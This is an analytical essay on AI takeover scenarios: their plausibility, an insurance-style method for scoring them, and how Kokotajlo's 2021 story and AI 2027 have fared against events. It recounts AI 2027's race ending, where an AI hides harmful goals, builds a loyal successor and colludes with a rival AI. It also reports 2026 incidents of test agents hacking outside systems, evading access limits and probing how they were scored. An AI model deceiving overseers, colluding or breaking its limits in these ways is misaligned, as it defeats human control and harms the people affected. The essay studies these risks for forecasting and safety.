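In his Nintil essay, Ricón discussed the idea that an AI will always find a way to win, using the Go program AlphaGo as his example. He suspected that this idea was one reason people had written so few takeover stories, since there seems little point in working out how the AI would win. He thought neglecting these stories was a mistake, because working through concrete scenarios can suggest precautions, even if the precautions don't remove all the danger.

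He also thought the comparison with the tenth century was misleading, because people then didn't know the physics behind air conditioning, whereas people now roughly know the laws of physics. He expected an AI's main steps to be recognisable, even if its detailed reasoning might be alien to us. It would try to protect itself and gain resources, probably by hacking, bribing and impersonating people at first. Later it would need to give orders to people and perhaps build robots.

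Ricón expected surprises in computing. Attackers had taken over phones by hiding what amounted to a small computer inside an image file, which hardly anyone would have thought possible. He was much more sceptical of a scenario in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy and, through a chain of accidents, starts a civil war in Brazil. A program can test an attack on software many times before using it, which isn't possible with a civil war. Intelligence also doesn't help much where chance decides the result, since even a superintelligence can't predict a fair coin toss better than a person can.

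The chess comparison also assumes that the stronger player starts from a position it can win. Stockfish will beat you from the normal starting position, but not if it has only a king and you have a king and queen. Ricón similarly says that an AI in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle, or in seventeenth-century London, couldn't do much, however intelligent it was. It becomes dangerous in a society where it can rent computers anonymously and pass for a person online.

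The chess comparison is a good reason not to demand an AI's exact moves, but it doesn't show that the AI could win from the position it would actually have. A concrete story can help by showing that at least one route is open. We know Stockfish beats people from its many games against them. There is no such record for takeovers, so someone who relies on the comparison still needs evidence about what AI systems could do in the real world.

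### Separating the storytellers from the people who set the odds

Ricón, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares all wrote their own stories and judged for themselves how much the stories proved. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the two jobs. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks professionally, would then judge how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do.

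The American government already does part of this for terrorism by requiring insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one case, insurers had to assume that a car bomb spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023, with the wind blowing towards the north-east.

Many of these details make the event less probable but make it possible to estimate the damage. The wind determines which buildings the material reaches, and the time affects how many people are at work. An insurer could barely estimate the cost of "a terrorist attack somewhere". The scenario could omit other details, such as the exact date, with little loss, since the bomb would probably have done about as much damage a week later.

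Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this exercise to AI and repeat it regularly. They regard existing scenarios, including AI 2027, as only a start. An agency, such as an insurer, a charity or part of a government, would write a story and send it to the underwriters. It would combine their estimates with lessons from real events, publish the story and the result, and then start again. Each round would describe a danger that nobody had thought of, so that people could discuss it and prepare for it.

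They argue that analysts who study only past events will underestimate the danger, because the worst disaster so far may not be the worst possible. Their model gives each type of catastrophe a rate λ, the average number of times it happens in a year, and an average loss ξ. The expected loss per year is λ × ξ. If an analyst who doesn't use invented stories has a probability π of noticing the danger anyway, her estimate will on average be too low by:

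(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If the underwriters expect a certain type of attack once every 200 years and think it would cost $50 billion, the expected loss is $250 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing the danger would, on average, count only $50 million of this and leave out $200 million. This calculation assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right.

### Why the underwriters should be independent

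A person who has spent weeks making a story convincing is poorly placed to say that it will almost certainly never happen. Underwriters who receive the finished story from another team have less invested in it. Carpenter and colleagues consider it critical to separate writers from underwriters in this way, so that the underwriters can approach a frightening story sceptically and give it a low probability. The writers can then be as imaginative as they like, since nobody takes a story's existence as a sign that it is likely.

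If the underwriters are too frightened themselves, one exaggerated estimate could lead a government to ban or delay an AI system for no good reason. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

In the model, the process can correct the writers' exaggeration if they are too anxious but the underwriters are not. But this result assumes that the underwriters become more accurate as the imagined disaster gets worse. That may be true of a car bomb, since insurers know a good deal about explosions and buildings, but it is much less obvious for an AI takeover, which is unlike anything they have insured.

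An insurance loss is also a strange way to measure the end of human control. Carpenter and colleagues warn against giving one imagined catastrophe an infinite loss, because any chance of it, however small, would then outweigh every benefit of AI. They don't say what figure to use instead, so their method seems better suited to large but limited disasters than to takeover stories.

Publishing the stories is also risky because criminals could learn from them, and so could an AI with harmful goals, which might then choose a plan that nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the stories secret, though that would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

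### Whether this solves the conjunction problem

Carpenter and colleagues don't discuss the conjunction rule or the conjunction fallacy, and their design only partly addresses the fallacy. Someone other than the writer estimates the story's probability, which should help if writers are too attached to their own stories. But the underwriters would see only the detailed version, like the forecasters in Istanbul who read about a Soviet invasion of Poland. Those forecasters hadn't invented the invasion, but they still gave higher estimates than the forecasters who didn't read about it.

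It also isn't clear what the underwriters' probability would refer to. Suppose they give the Atlanta bombing a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. That could be the chance of an attack of this kind anywhere in the country, or only of an attack on that exact corner. If it's only that corner, and 500 corners across the country are equally likely targets, the chance of an attack on at least one of them is about 5%, and a government would prepare very differently for that than for a 1 in 10,000 risk.

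The model combines estimates for stories of the same type into a rate for that type of catastrophe, which suggests that each estimate covers more than the exact story. But Carpenter and colleagues say that people using their method judge a specific story, while most prediction markets use a vague event, such as a terrorist attack in Paris before a certain date. They leave open which parts of a story the underwriters need in order to estimate the frequency and severity of such an event.

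The agency could avoid much of this confusion by asking underwriters to estimate the damage from the full story and the probability from a broader description, such as "a radioactive bomb in any American city". For a takeover story, they could estimate the probability of a takeover by any route before reading about a particular one.

Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of their method, though they say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. A trial could include a check for the conjunction fallacy with little extra work. The agency would ask some underwriters for the probability of the detailed story and others for the probability of the broader event. If the detailed story got the higher probability, separating the writers from the underwriters would not have been enough to prevent the fallacy.

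## How detailed AI forecasts written as stories have fared

Most takeover stories are hard to check because their writers don't say when each event should happen. Daniel Kokotajlo has published two that give dates, one by himself in 2021 and one with colleagues in 2025. Enough time has passed to compare the earlier parts of both with what happened.

### Writing the future one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for the Vignettes Workshop, whose participants wrote detailed histories of the future. He described 2022 first, then each later year through 2026, assuming each time that everything he had described so far had happened. His method therefore follows the chain rule of probability.

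He worked forwards because most storytellers begin with an ending and arrange events to reach it, and real events don't happen that way. He also thought that discussions of AI were too abstract, and that writing down a concrete example could show someone that a possibility was more or less plausible than they had believed. His standard was that he should know of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible. At several points he found his next step implausible but couldn't think of a better one.

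Kokotajlo expected events to diverge from his story quickly. He asked anyone who later criticized him for the divergence to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. The comparison is fair because a vaguer forecast would have had fewer chances to be wrong.

### Why the likeliest path can arrive too early

A story can meet Kokotajlo's standard and still be very improbable. Suppose superintelligence requires three technical advances, one after another, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. If a writer always chooses the more likely option, superintelligence arrives after three years in the story. That path is the most likely one, but it has only a 22% chance. The next most likely paths, in which one advance takes three years and the other two take one year each, have a 14% chance each.

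But there is a 78% chance that superintelligence takes longer than three years, because at least one advance will probably be slow. The median is five years. With ten advances instead of three, the writer's path would still be the most likely single path, but its probability would be only 0.6%. It would take ten years, compared with a median of 18.

In a later note on the story, Kokotajlo said that in 2021 his median forecast for advanced AI had been around 2029. Yet in an unfinished draft that continued the story into 2027, AI took over that year. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, so he published only the part up to 2026. He suspected that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading.

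Choosing the most likely next step doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose there is a 60% chance that governments leave AI companies alone, after which three outcomes are equally likely, and a 40% chance that they regulate the companies, after which one outcome is 90% likely. A writer who starts with the more likely policy ends up with a story that has a 20% chance of happening and misses one that has a 36% chance. To avoid this, a writer has to compare whole stories.

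### What the 2021 story got right and wrong

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, acknowledge that the 2021 story got many things wrong but call it surprisingly successful overall. They say it predicted four developments more than a year before ChatGPT appeared:

- AI systems would reason by writing out their thoughts.
- They would give better answers when they ran for longer.
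- The United States would restrict exports of AI chips.
- Companies would spend $100 million on training a single system.

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date of Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo.

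Some of the story's dates were too late. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but AI reached a high standard in 2022. He expected AI assistants to become useful for serious work in 2026, but by September 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was already earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

The story was most wrong about politics and society. In it, Kamala Harris wins the 2024 American election. By 2026, censorship and AI propaganda have divided the internet into separate territories, including a Christian one that Mormons created, with its own email and payment systems. Kokotajlo later said that he had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda.

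His successful predictions were mostly about broad technical trends, for which he had evidence, while the Mormon internet was closer to a burdensome detail. This comparison is rough, because a story with dozens of predictions will get some right by luck, and people tend to remember those. A better test would count every prediction in his story and in other stories from 2021.

### The two endings of AI 2027

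AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the sequel that Kokotajlo had promised. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each speeding up work on the next. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that one of the systems, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. A committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, partly because a Chinese company is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins the trust of the American government and makes a secret deal with China's leading AI. In 2030, an AI the two designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain confirms that Agent-4 has harmful goals and shuts it down, and people stay in control.

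On the AI 2027 website, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they chose a story because claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". They hoped that a full picture would raise questions nobody had thought to ask, and that people could check later who had been right. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a possible future, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the first version in chronological order, then discarded it and started again, which gave them a chance to compare whole stories.

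They also tried to limit the damage from doubtful details. They weren't sure that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and knew that the idea made readers sceptical, so the AI in their story only lobbies in ordinary ways, though very skilfully. They tell readers how much depends on another detail, that the AI systems think in a form people can't read. They say that other developments could have much the same effect, but that the story would be importantly different, and more hopeful, if AI systems still reasoned in readable English.

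On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any specific answer would be unlikely (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

So it matters how a writer divides up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI has the goals its makers intended, and a 10% chance of each of seven harmful goals. Two writers each choose the most likely option at every step. One picks from a list of all eight possibilities, chooses the intended goals, and tells a happy story. The other starts by asking whether the goals are harmful. There is a 70% chance that they are, so this writer then chooses one of the harmful goals and tells a story about a takeover.

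### Whether 2027 was ever the expected date

When the authors published the story, 2027 was their mode, or single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task as well as the best engineers but faster and more cheaply, was 2030, while in the story it arrives in March 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note so that readers wouldn't assume from the title that they had expected all this to happen in 2027.

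The most likely year can still be unlikely. If 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, the date has an 80% chance of being wrong. A story has to put each event at a particular time, and the most likely one is a reasonable choice. But the note came more than seven months after publication, when many people had no doubt already read the story.

The dates came partly from a mathematical model of how quickly AI was improving at programming. It used an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks the AI can complete. Time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

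titotal, who had investigated the diamondoid machines, objected to this version in a long critique in 2025. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

In the forecast's model, the length of tasks that AI systems can do (their time horizon) becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it is now an hour or only a second. titotal thought the authors had too little evidence for such a strong assumption. titotal also complained that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model.

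The authors later corrected the graph. They also revised the model, which moved its median date back by about a year and a half. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, had accepted that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement about whether the doublings would keep getting faster. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

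The method based on programmers' speed can be worked out by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that AI could replace them entirely once it made them 20 times as fast. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If it doubled every three and a half months, it would take about 15 months.

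All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people had estimated the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that these people might have unconsciously chosen numbers that fitted their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first.

### Rejecting many details at once

Critics have also attacked the story rather than its dates. Gary Marcus, for example, gave the "race" ending a tiny probability. Lifland's remark about the AI's goals suggests the authors would largely agree that their exact story is improbable.

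*My response to AI 2027* (2025) goes further by disputing an assumption behind many of the later details. It questions whether the leading AI would so quickly gain "godlike economic and destructive powers", leaving aside when powerful AI will arrive. If other people's AI systems and defences improved at a similar rate, many events in the ending might not happen. People might detect the biological weapons in time, for example, or notice that the AI was manipulating their governments. This is a better objection than a list of unlikely details, because choosing a different weapon or company wouldn't answer it.

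*AI 2027* invited critics to write their own stories, starting from wherever they thought it first went wrong, and offered prizes for the best ones. The AI Futures Project has since published an alternative, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind it. This is closer to the real situation in early 2026.

### Grading the predictions

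The earliest checks of AI 2027 were encouraging. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by a reader, found that nearly everything forecast for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. But a month is a fairly long delay for a forecast made less than five months ahead, and the check was generous. The authors had predicted that the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by the middle of 2025, but the best score was only 81% at the end of the year.

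The AI Futures Project then graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the story's numerical measures averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, and it judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
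| When its valuation reached $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors calculated the average by grouping related predictions and then averaging the groups. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which had grown roughly as expected. They thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they used the lower, grouped average.

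An average also hides large differences. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out a score of only 17% for how much AI was speeding up AI research. One of the authors replied that the score was low mostly because they now thought AI had been helping less at the start than they first estimated. Progress from that lower starting point may have been reasonably fast, but AI was still contributing less than in the story.

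In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. At that pace, he expected AI to be able to replace a company's programmers in mid-2027. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had used the 65% figure and put that milestone in 2028. The higher estimate may not mean progress had accelerated, because the project had also stopped counting some older predictions, including the missed programming scores from mid-2025.

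They also admitted to some clear mistakes. The story had China combining its AI projects and making computing power a national priority by the middle of 2026, but they saw no sign of this. The mistake matters because competition with China is one of OpenBrain's reasons for keeping Agent-4. But the American companies were closer together than in the story, and a close American rival could create the same pressure. The vote could still happen if the writers replaced "a Chinese company" with "a competitor".

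### The November 2026 revision

The evidence changed again in November 2026, after METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

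Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives an AI-driven speed of about 1.7 times the old rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. Although the three methods had agreed in August, even his version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

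The new estimate is also uncertain. METR said its 80% figure was a guess. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the overall speed could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. If it were 1.1 times and the 80% figure were unchanged, AI would have made progress only 8% faster.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of an AI able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argued that when progress is accelerating, a small change in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

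In February, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the story. By November, the authors thought a closely related measure was ahead of the story. China still hadn't combined its AI projects, though, so this didn't show that the whole story was five months early.

### What a good grade can't show

Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare real events with the timeline in AI 2027. If events are happening in roughly the expected order but more slowly, they move the later dates back. This is useful even if the exact story is very improbable. But later events may differ from the scenario even when the early ones happen on schedule.

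AI 2027 splits into its race and slowdown endings at the committee's vote. Both endings share everything before the vote, so correct predictions about 2025 and 2026 fit both equally well. Even a perfect record up to the vote would not show that a takeover was more likely than a slowdown.

A percentage also gives equal weight to every detail, though some matter more than others. If nine out of ten predictions come true, the story as a whole is still wrong, but how much the error matters depends on which prediction failed. A mistaken company valuation would hardly affect the ending, but the race ending couldn't happen if Agent-4 had the goals its makers intended.

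The predictions that matter most for a takeover are the hardest to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong pointed out that the authors could measure test scores and revenue carefully, but nobody could yet measure whether an AI had the right goals, which might become clear only after something had gone badly wrong.

Events up to November 2026 did not test the prediction of a takeover itself. If no takeover happens by the end of 2030, the race ending will have been wrong, but the general claim that AI will take over could still come true later. Hardly anyone would survive the race ending to assess the forecast.

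### The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents

In July 2026, some details of takeover stories happened in real life. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said it found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

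There were other cases. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

A sceptic can therefore no longer dismiss a story just because its AI agents break into outside computers or cooperate in large numbers in ways their developers didn't authorise. AI 2027 may have been too optimistic about security. By this point in the story, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disloyal employees, but the AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against current AI agents.

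But the attack does not closely resemble AI 2027. In that scenario, Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre, because it can gain more power by appearing trustworthy. The real agents acted conspicuously, and people found out. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was being scored, which is a much narrower aim than controlling the world.

How much the attack should change a reader's mind depends on what she expected. Suppose she gave a 2% chance to a takeover story that required AI agents to break into outside systems. If she had thought such break-ins 50% likely, the story's probability should double to 4%, provided her estimates for the other steps stay the same. If she had thought them 95% likely, it should rise only to 2.1%. The general claim should also become more probable, because many other routes to a takeover involve hacking.

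She may also have reason to change the other steps. The attack showed that safeguards had failed, which could make her more worried about those that remain. But it also warned people, and companies that have seen their own agents misbehave may be quicker to shut down a dangerous system, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. In September, for example, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites.

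The later steps of most takeover stories are still imaginary. Nobody has reported an AI that kept running for long after its developers tried to stop it, designed a successor to serve its own goals, or gained control of the factories and power stations it would need to operate without people. In July, OpenAI could still act against its agents once it knew what they had done.
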